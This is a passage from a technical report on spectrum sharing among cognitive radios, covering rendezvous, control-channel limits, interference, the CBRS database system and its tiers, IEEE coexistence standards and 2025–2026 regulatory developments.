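The rule requires both agents' clocks to show the same slot number, but agents that haven't yet made contact can't exchange messages to synchronize them. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated a version for clocks that disagree, with 60 usable channels per agent. It beat random hopping when the agents had at least about 28 of those channels in common.

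In larger groups, two agents that have met can restrict themselves to the channels they share, but this can make them harder for a third agent to find. In simulations where all three agents had only one channel in common, alternating between the shared channels and their full channel lists worked better.

*Optimal Rendezvous Strategies for Different Environments in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) notes that most work on rendezvous assumes each agent's list of available channels stays fixed. But a primary user that returns during the search can remove the only channel on which two agents could have met.

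### A control channel that fills up

A dedicated control channel makes the search unnecessary, but a primary user may take it over. Even if that never happens, the control channel can limit the whole network. Azarfar, Frigon and Sansò (2014), in *Delay Analysis of Multichannel Opportunistic Spectrum Access MAC Protocols*, model agents that use one channel for requests and the others for data. In each time slot, an agent with data to send transmits a request with probability p. A request gets through only if nobody else sends one in the same slot. If g agents are competing, the chance that one of them succeeds is

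g p (1 − p)^(g−1) χ

where χ is the chance that the control channel itself works in that slot.

For ten agents and a perfect control channel, the best choice is p = 0.1, which gives an average of 0.39 reservations per slot. The agents can therefore reserve a data channel only about once every 2.6 slots, however many data channels are free. If a packet takes 1.5 slots to send, an average of only 0.6 data channels can be busy, so adding a second data channel would hardly help. If a packet takes 15 slots, an average of up to about six can be busy.

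The results of Azarfar and colleagues fit this calculation. With ten users and short packets, extra data channels brought no gain. With packets ten times as long, adding data channels reduced the delay up to six channels and changed it little beyond that. They then split ten users and ten channels into two groups, each with its own control channel. This left eight data channels instead of nine, but cut the delay at every level of traffic and let the network carry more traffic.

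Attackers can exploit the same bottleneck. According to *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a few fake control messages are enough to saturate the channel, and they are hard to detect because they look like genuine ones. In the model above, one fake request per slot would stop all ten agents from reserving anything, even if the attacker never transmitted on a data channel.

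Agents can avoid depending on one channel by sending control messages over different channels. In one scheme, every radio hops through the channels in its own order, and a sender tunes to the receiver's current channel, so several pairs can make contact at the same time. Song and Xie (2011) simulated this scheme in *On the Spectrum Handoff for Cognitive Radio Ad Hoc Networks* and found higher throughput than when all radios hopped together and only one pair could make contact in each slot. However, the sender has to know the receiver's hopping order, so the scheme doesn't help radios make first contact. *Opportunistic Spectrum Sharing in Dynamic Access Networks* (2016) adds that hopping makes it harder to respond when a primary user reclaims a channel.

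### Interference that the agents don't see

A transmitter that listens before it sends measures interference at its own position, not at the receiver, where it matters. Suppose two transmitters stand on opposite sides of a building and a receiver at the corner can hear both. Neither transmitter hears the other, so each finds the channel free and sends. If each signal arrives at 15 times the noise power, the ratio of the wanted signal to interference plus noise drops from 15 to 15/16, and its rate falls from 4 bits/s/Hz to about 1.

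A hidden transmitter can interfere at a receiver but can't hear the radio sending to that receiver. One remedy is a short exchange before the data, in which the sender asks to transmit and the receiver answers. The hidden transmitter can't hear the request, but it can hear the answer and wait. This works only if it can decode the answer and isn't sending when the answer arrives.

Conflict graphs also miss weak signals that add up, because they only record conflicts between pairs of links. Suppose a receiver tolerates an interference of 1, and three distant links each add 0.4. None of the three is a conflict on its own, so all four links may get the same channel, and the receiver then gets 1.2. This can happen even when every agent follows the agreement, and checking the links in pairs won't reveal the problem.

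In one example from *SINR Diagrams* (2008), a graph indicates that a receiver can hear its station, but three other stations together drown it out. A graph can also be too strict. In another example, the graph rules out reception while several stations are transmitting, but one station's signal is strong enough to get through.

Agents could set a lower threshold for conflict, such as a third of what the receiver tolerates. The receiver's link would then conflict with all three distant links and get a channel without any of them. This is stricter than necessary, because two of them together add only 0.8 and could stay on the channel. It would also fail against ten links that add 0.2 each, because each is below the threshold but they total 2. *How Well Can Graphs Represent Wireless Interference?* (2014) describes real interference as cumulative and asymmetric, but it constructs graphs that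 approximate it closely enough to improve the guarantees for scheduling transmissions.

Agents on different channels can still interfere, because imperfect filters let some power leak into neighbouring channels. Suppose a nearby transmitter's signal arrives with 1,000 times the power of the noise, and 1% of it leaks into the next channel. A receiver there gets interference at 10 times the noise power. If its own signal is 15 times the noise, the SINR falls from 15 to 15/11, and the rate drops from 4 bits/s/Hz to about 1.2. Two agents that agree to use adjacent channels can therefore cooperate as planned, and one of them can still lose most of its capacity.

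Many designs ignore power that leaks between channels. Baziza Paz and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier learning methods for sharing wireless resources, and only one of the seven accounts for leakage. In their simulation, the leaked power depends on how far apart two channels are. The agents' SINR measurements already include it, so agents don't have to announce it. An agent that relied only on its neighbours' announced channels would miss it. The simulation doesn't separate losses caused by leakage from those caused by crowding.

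### Agreements that go out of date

An agent's information about a channel can become useless in a fraction of a second. In *Load-aware Channel Selection for 802.11 WLANs with Limited Measurement* (2013), a Wi-Fi access point measured the traffic on 13 channels in turn, for 10 milliseconds each. In one round, channels 1 and 5 were busy 77% of the time and channel 13 was busy 46%, so channel 13 looked best. In the next round, about 130 milliseconds later, channel 1 was busy 9% of the time and channel 13 was busy 51%. An access point that acted on the first round would have chosen badly, and one that reacted to every round would have kept switching channels and disconnecting its users.

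Collecting information for longer smooths out such jumps, but some of the information is then out of date. *Concurrent Decentralized Channel Allocation and Access Point Selection using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes this trade-off for learning agents in Wi-Fi networks. In that design, each agent reconsiders its choice about every three minutes, so the time lost to switching is negligible, and uses a sliding window of recent results to decide.

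The most abrupt change is the return of a primary user, which makes every secondary user on the channel leave at once. If they all choose the best remaining channel, they collide there. When Song and Xie simulated ten pairs of secondary users doing this, throughput was almost zero. Choosing at random is better, but if ten pairs choose among ten free channels, each pair has only about a 39% chance of getting a channel to itself.

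In Song and Xie's solution, agents that have to leave their channels choose new ones in a shared random order. They meet on a common channel, and each works out the same order from the current time, for example B, A, C. In that order, each broadcasts its list of free channels, starting with the one most likely to stay free. B takes channel 2, the first on its list. A and C cross channel 2 off their lists, and A takes channel 3. C takes the best channel left on its list. Every agent can work out all the choices from the broadcasts, so no two pick the same channel. Local bargaining among the same agents needed two messages per agent instead of one, which led to longer interruptions and lower throughput.

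Agents can also leave a channel before the primary user arrives. In another simulation by Song and Xie, agents used a channel's past traffic to predict whether it would stay free. With heavy traffic, they achieved 30% more throughput than agents that moved only after a collision, and they collided with primary users less often. The primary users in the simulation started transmitting at random but at a steady average rate. Past traffic would be of little use for predicting when a primary user that rarely transmits, such as an emergency service, will need the channel.

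Moving to another channel can be worse than waiting. Azarfar and colleagues compared two kinds of agents. When a primary user appeared, one kind stopped transmitting and waited for it to finish, while the other returned to the control channel to reserve another channel. Waiting cut the delay by about half, because every move meant competing for a reservation again. In their model, a primary user's presence in one slot is independent of its presence in the next, so a new channel is no more likely to stay free than the old one. But if a primary user usually stays for an hour, a secondary user has to move.

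### Agents that keep dodging each other

Two cooperative agents can keep interfering with each other even when no primary user is present. Suppose both are on channel 1 and channel 2 is empty. Both detect this and move to channel 2, where they interfere again. Channel 1 is now empty, so both move back. If they check at the same times and follow the same rule, this never ends, although each moves to avoid the other.

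One remedy is for agents to decide at random whether to move. If two conflicting agents each move with a probability of one half, exactly one of them moves half the time, and the conflict lasts two rounds on average. Wi-Fi uses a similar method, called random back-off, to decide which station transmits first, as *Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (2018) explains. A station listens until the channel is free, then picks a random number and counts down from it. It pauses the countdown whenever it hears another transmission, and transmits when it reaches zero.

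Two Wi-Fi stations that draw the same random waiting time collide. If they choose among 16 waiting times, this happens one time in 16. With ten stations, two or more share the shortest waiting time about 28% of the time. Stations therefore double the range of waiting times after a collision, which makes another tie less likely but leaves the channel idle for longer.

Another remedy is to stagger the decisions, so that the second agent sees what the first has done and stays where it is. Agents that reconsider infrequently are likely to decide at different times even without coordination. Suppose two access points each reconsider every three minutes, starting at random moments, and need one second to notice a neighbour's move. They would act on the same outdated information in about 1% of cycles.

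### Radios that don't take part

Radios can follow an agreement only if they can understand it. This problem arises in unlicensed bands and would also apply to secondary users. Wi-Fi shares some unlicensed bands with systems based on LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard. Engineers designed LTE for licensed spectrum, where a base station decides who transmits when and does not need to listen first.

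An LTE system that transmits continuously keeps a nearby Wi-Fi station's countdown paused, so the station never sends anything. The station is following a rule that works well among Wi-Fi stations, but the LTE system doesn't follow that rule. If the LTE signal is too weak to pause the countdown, the station transmits at the same time, and either receiver may lose data.

LTE systems for unlicensed bands either switch off for part of the time or listen before they transmit. Switching off is cruder because the LTE system can start again in the middle of a Wi-Fi transmission. If a Wi-Fi transmission takes 4 milliseconds and LTE restarts at a random point within it, the Wi-Fi station loses 2 milliseconds of airtime on average. That is a fifth of the gap if LTE switches off for 10 milliseconds, but only 2.5% if it switches off for 80. But if LTE also stays on for 80 milliseconds, a phone call over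 Wi-Fi would have to wait that long for the next gap.

Agents that negotiate have to treat a system that does not negotiate as a primary user that never answers. They can measure when and where it transmits and divide the remaining spectrum. If they have already split four channels and the outsider occupies one, the agent that loses its channel has a claim to a share of the other three, so they need to negotiate again.

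### More agents, more messages

As an area gets more crowded, the number of messages grows faster than the number of agents. In Mir and colleagues' contract net, reaching an agreement took about twice as many messages when more primary users were available to ask. If the numbers of primary and secondary users both double, twice as many agents negotiate and each contacts twice as many others, so the total number of messages can quadruple.

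Competition for the control channel makes this worse. The table shows the average number of slots an agent waits for a successful request, calculated with the formula of Azarfar and colleagues and assuming that the control channel always works and every agent always has data to send.

| Competing agents | Wait if agents adjust p to their number | Wait if p stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 slots | 15 slots |
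| 10 | 26 slots | 26 slots |
| 20 | 53 slots | 74 slots |
| 40 | 107 slots | 609 slots |

If agents send requests less often as more of them compete, the wait grows in proportion to their number. If they don't, most requests collide, and forty agents get fewer requests through in total than five would. To adjust how often it sends requests, each agent needs to know roughly how many others are competing.

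Throughput can also fall as a network grows. In *Pliable Cognitive MAC for Heterogeneous Adaptive Cognitive Radio Sensor Networks*, total throughput rose up to seven nodes and then declined. The decline was steepest with a single channel and barely visible with many.

Vehicles run into a similar limit. *Performance Analysis of the IEEE 802.11p Multichannel MAC Protocol* examines a system in which all vehicles tune to one control channel for a fixed period, reserve other channels there, and then switch to them. When many vehicles are close together, the period ends before some can make a reservation, so the other channels are partly empty while vehicles still have data to send.

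Adding agents does less harm if only the agents affected by a change have to communicate. In Song and Xie's scheme, only agents that are leaving a channel at the same moment broadcast their lists. When the number of secondary users rose from 10 to 40, the average interruption grew by only 14.5% with ten channels and 16% with five. With two channels it grew by 105%, probably because agents had to wait for a channel to become free, which sending fewer messages cannot prevent.

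Agents can also spread their requests over several channels. *Channel Assignment With Access Contention Resolution for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) recommends this when there are few channels relative to the number of users. When there are many more channels than users, its method gives each user a separate set, so they don't need to compete.

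## Do agents negotiate in licensed bands today?

Secondary users of licensed bands rarely bargain with one another. Instead, a database grants or refuses each radio's request to transmit. The main working example is the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which covers the US band from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) cites an industry count of more than 442,000 base stations.

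### Three tiers and a gatekeeper

The rules in the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) divide users into three tiers:

- Primary users are mainly navy radars, along with some satellite earth stations.
- Priority Access licensees buy 10 MHz channels, each for ten years in one county.
- General Authorized Access (GAA) users need no licence and take whatever the others leave.

A county can have at most seven priority channels, so at least 80 of the 150 MHz stay open to GAA users wherever no primary user needs them. GAA users may also use a priority channel where its licensee isn't using it.

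No base station may transmit until a Spectrum Access System (SAS) authorises it. Private companies run these systems with the FCC's approval. An SAS calculates which channels a base station can use at its location, and at what power.

### One grant, from request to withdrawal

Suppose a port on the Virginia coast wants 20 MHz to control its cranes. With Google's SAS, as Google Cloud's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device overview* and its companion pages describe it, the process would go like this:

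1. Registration. A certified installer signs a record of the base station's location and antenna, and the base station sends it to the SAS.
2. Inquiry. The base station asks which channels are free. The SAS replies with a list and the highest power it would allow on each.
3. Grant. The base station requests two grants of 10 MHz. A single 20 MHz grant would be riskier, because a radar on either half would suspend all of it.
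4. Heartbeat. A grant only reserves the channel. To transmit, the base station must send a "heartbeat" message for each grant, about once a minute near the coast. Each approval lasts four minutes.
5. Suspension. Sensors along the coast detect a navy radar. The SAS suspends the grants that would disturb it, and the port's base station finds out from the reply to its next heartbeat. It has 60 seconds to stop.
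6. Return. The grant still exists, so the SAS can authorise it again after the radar has gone.

The SAS has 300 seconds from the sensors' report to confirm that the base station has stopped or moved to another channel. The time limits hold even if the port's internet link fails just after a heartbeat, because the base station's permission runs out after four minutes. Google Cloud's *Validate CBSD interoperability with SAS* then requires it to stop transmitting in less than a minute.

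When a radar appears, only some of the base stations on its channel have to stop transmitting. Each night, the SAS ranks the grants by how much interference they would cause in a given protected area, and puts the worst on a "move list" of those that must stop. Suppose the limit is 10 units and five base stations would contribute 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. The three weakest add up to 6 and can stay. The next would bring the total to 12, so the SAS lists the last two. The list settles who has to give way, which the networks in the DARPA contest had to guess. A new grant near the coast always spends its first day on the move list, so if a radar arrived that day, the port would have to stop transmitting however little interference the port caused.

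Defense Department security rules bar the SAS from telling base stations which channels a radar has affected, according to Google Cloud's *CBSD operator best practices*. A base station can still detect that its own grant has stopped. If neighbouring agents pooled such observations, they could roughly track the navy's use of the band, which is one reason a government might prefer a trusted intermediary to open negotiation.

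Base stations that use different SASs can still interfere with one another. The Wireless Innovation Forum (WInnForum), an industry body that writes standards for the band, addresses this in its *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018). Every 24 hours, all the SASs exchange their records and run the same algorithms on them. They lower some base stations' power so that the total interference stays within the limits. According to Google Cloud, they reserve a small part of the allowed interference for base stations that arrive during the next day, and a newcomer that needs more than is left may have to wait until the next night. The SASs cooperate closely, but they don't bargain, because none of them can make a counter-offer.

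### How the lowest tier shares

Most CBRS base stations depend on General Authorized Access (GAA), the tier with the least protection. Boulware and Romaniello's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* reports that in July 2024, 71.4% of base stations had only GAA grants and 94.9% had at least one.

GAA users have no right to protection from one another. Operators of high-power outdoor base stations, which may use up to 50 watts per 10 MHz, must "make every effort to cooperate" in choosing frequencies, according to the eCFR. If their stations interfere with each other, they are expected to find a technical solution or another arrangement that suits both. The rules place this duty on the operators and set no protocol for their radios to follow.

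Tusha, Tusha and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment*, measured a network that the school district in South Bend, Indiana, runs for students' families. The network had 18 transmitters, but the band has room for only seven separate 20 MHz channels, so some had to share. The SAS listed every channel as available. Driving around with test phones, the researchers found that two transmitters 1.6 km apart were interfering on the same channel. They had one moved to a channel that Verizon used nearby, but not in that direction. The moved transmitter's peak speed rose from 100 to 120 Mbit/s, but its median speed didn't change.

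Both transmitters belonged to the school district, so it could fix the problem by planning better, without negotiating. The district had less control over Verizon, which was using up to five 20 MHz channels of the band in the area. Verizon also ran 5G just above the band's upper edge, where the rules allow more than 300 times as much power per megahertz. The district's transmitters next to that edge had a median speed 12 Mbit/s lower than those on other channels. An SAS has no authority over the 5G band, so it couldn't have settled that conflict.

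Operators can coordinate voluntarily through a coexistence group, a set of base stations that follow one policy on interference. *CBRS Standards and Commercialization* (Yallapragada, 2020) describes a coexistence manager that manages the group together with the SAS and can be part of the SAS. According to RCR Wireless, base stations in a group can also tell the SAS that they will manage interference among themselves. If a factory with ten base stations stands next to a warehouse with five, and 80 MHz is free, the SAS could give each site 40 MHz and leave the factory to schedule its own ten. Two networks would then compete for spectrum instead of 15 base stations, but the SAS would set each network's share by formula rather than negotiation.

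WInnForum has recommended three schemes for keeping GAA users apart, according to NIST's *GAA Coexistence and Dynamic Spectrum Access*. Sahoo and Gao simulated one of them with and without coexistence groups. The OnGo Alliance, the band's trade group, published its own specification, *Collaborative GAA Coexistence*, in 2023. In October 2024, the alliance and the company Digital Global Systems added a list of best practices because both expected more interference as more companies built private networks.

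### Standards that let neighbours contend

Two earlier standards left more of the work to the secondary networks themselves. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, wrote both for TV white space, the television channels that no station uses in a given area.

The IEEE published 802.22, a standard for rural broadband, in 2011. A base station reports its GPS position to a database, which returns the television channels available there. Networks can have ranges of up to 100 km, so neighbouring ones often overlap, and the standard includes a way for them to coordinate over the air.

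Base stations divide time into blocks of 160 milliseconds, each containing 16 frames. At the end of a frame they can leave a short window for beacons, which identify the network and list the frames it plans to use. Customers' radios near the edge of one network pick up the neighbour's beacons and pass the contents to their own base station, so two base stations that can't hear each other can still coordinate. This removes much of the hidden transmitter problem. Neighbours also use beacons to schedule their quiet periods together, since one network's transmissions would drown out the television signal the other is listening for.

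If there are enough channels, each network picks one that its neighbours aren't using. If only one is left, they compete for frames. A network that needs a frame sends a request containing a random number, the current holder draws a number too, and the better number wins the frame. Two networks that always want every frame would each get about eight of every 16 on average. Networks don't have to reveal how much traffic they have or agree on what is fair. But the lottery isn't weighted by need, and a radio altered to send only winning numbers could take every frame.

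Networks of different designs can't read one another's beacons. IEEE 802.19.1, published in 2014, was meant for that case. It adds three components:

- A coexistence enabler in each network reports the network's location, available channels and measurements, and passes on any instructions.
- A discovery server works out which networks are close enough to interfere with one another.
- A coexistence manager uses this information to advise a network or to choose its channel. Managers that serve neighbouring networks can exchange information and coordinate their choices.

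A network can use the service only for information and make its own decision, or it can let the manager decide. Like the common language in the DARPA contest, the standard lets networks coordinate without decoding one another's signals, but it is more demanding because a managed network has to follow instructions.

The 802.22 standard led to some trials but few products, and 802.19.1 had little commercial use. Few white space networks were built, so most had no neighbour to coordinate with. In the US, an auction that ended in 2017 also moved television stations into fewer channels, which left less white space. Research was also limited. *Survey of Spectrum Sharing for Inter-Technology Coexistence* (2017) found only a few studies of different secondary technologies sharing CBRS, and all of them used a central database to assign channels.

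### Decisions and trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent US decisions rely on exclusive licences, fixed boundaries or deals between people. In July 2026 the FCC adopted rules to auction 160 MHz just above the existing 5G band for licensed use. That January it had created a class of higher-power outdoor devices for the 6 GHz band that use geofencing to avoid protected areas, according to NAPCO's *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order*. That February it adopted 900 MHz rules with a "negotiation-based process", in which licence holders reach private agreements county by county (FCC, 2026).

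CBRS may change because the FCC is considering higher power limits and a 2025 law that orders the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum does not exempt the band, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). Mobile carriers and supporters of sharing also disagree about 4.4 GHz. The FCC's chairman considers an auction there years away, according to Neenan's *Carriers, Sharing Proponents Publish Dueling Reports on 4.4 GHz* (2026).

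*Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom is trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper 6 GHz band. This is a choice about which service may use which frequencies. Licensed Shared Access, Europe's best-known sharing scheme, gives a few licensees protected access to a primary user's band, much like the middle tier of CBRS. It has no tier of unprotected users who would need to negotiate.

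The trials closest to the methods of negotiating agents focus on how quickly spectrum can be shared. WInnForum has been preparing for a demonstration in the lower 3 GHz band, which the US military uses heavily for radar. Its first report, from April 2025, compares the time scales of different sharing methods, according to *Newly Approved Document Sets the Stage for Lower 3 GHz Spectrum Sharing* (2025). A companion report covers sharing that adapts within seconds instead of minutes or hours. Joseph Mitola, who proposed cognitive radio, now leads another WInnForum group, set up to build a cloud-based demonstration of spectrum coordination for event organisers and first responders (WInnForum, 2026).

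None of these decisions or trials depends on agents that negotiate. Machine learning is being added to the central system instead. Federated Wireless, the largest SAS operator, is adding AI models of how signals travel to decide how to allocate CBRS capacity, according to Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies*.

### Central database or negotiating agents?

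The strongest argument for a database is that someone is accountable for protecting the primary user. The FCC can ask an SAS to confirm that base stations in an area have shut down, and the SAS must keep most of its records for at least five years. If a radar suffers interference, investigators can look up who had a grant and at what power. Agents that negotiate over the air create no such record unless someone designs one, and each operator could blame the others when their combined signals cause interference. A database also makes cheating harder, since it can withdraw a grant instead of relying on neighbours to punish a breach.

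However, an SAS calculates interference from the locations and antenna details that operators report, so false reports can make its results wrong, a problem negotiating agents also face. Certified installers sign most of these records, which reduces the risk, and an SAS can order base stations to report the signal strength they measure.

Negotiating agents are faster than an SAS and have better local information. An SAS recalculates power limits once a day and has five minutes to clear a channel for a radar, while access points in FLEX reach an agreement in milliseconds. The SAS's list of free channels didn't show the interference in South Bend, but agents could have detected it from their own users' reception. The value of speed depends on how long the gaps last. Five minutes is a negligible loss if a radar stays in port for a week, but the SAS process is far too slow to use a gap of ten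 seconds.

A database is also a single point of failure. A base station near the coast must stop transmitting within minutes of losing contact with its SAS. Elsewhere, Google Cloud has extended its permissions from four minutes to six hours, enough to last through most outages. Because base stations must stop when their permissions run out, the primary user stays protected if the system fails. Agents that lose their control channel could keep using an out-of-date agreement, which would keep them connected but put the primary user at risk.

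Competition between SAS operators was supposed to spread the risk, but Google, one of six approved operators, will shut its system on 10 June 2027. Federated Wireless handled about 85% of the market in June 2026, and *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a last-minute rush could disrupt service. Customers can't avoid a gap by keeping grants from both systems overnight, because the nightly process terminates the grants of any base station that has them from more than one SAS. After the switch, a coastal base station also spends its first day on the move list again.

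The two approaches can be combined, with a database protecting the primary user and agents bargaining within its limits. The CBRS rules already allow something similar for the upper tiers. A priority licensee can agree to accept more interference than the standard limit, and a satellite earth station can make such a deal with a nearby base station if an SAS operator agrees to enforce the terms. People negotiate these deals, but the arrangement doesn't require human negotiators. With an SAS enforcing the terms, agents wouldn't need the threats and punishments used in repeated games. GAA users can't make such deals because they have no right to protection from one another to give up.
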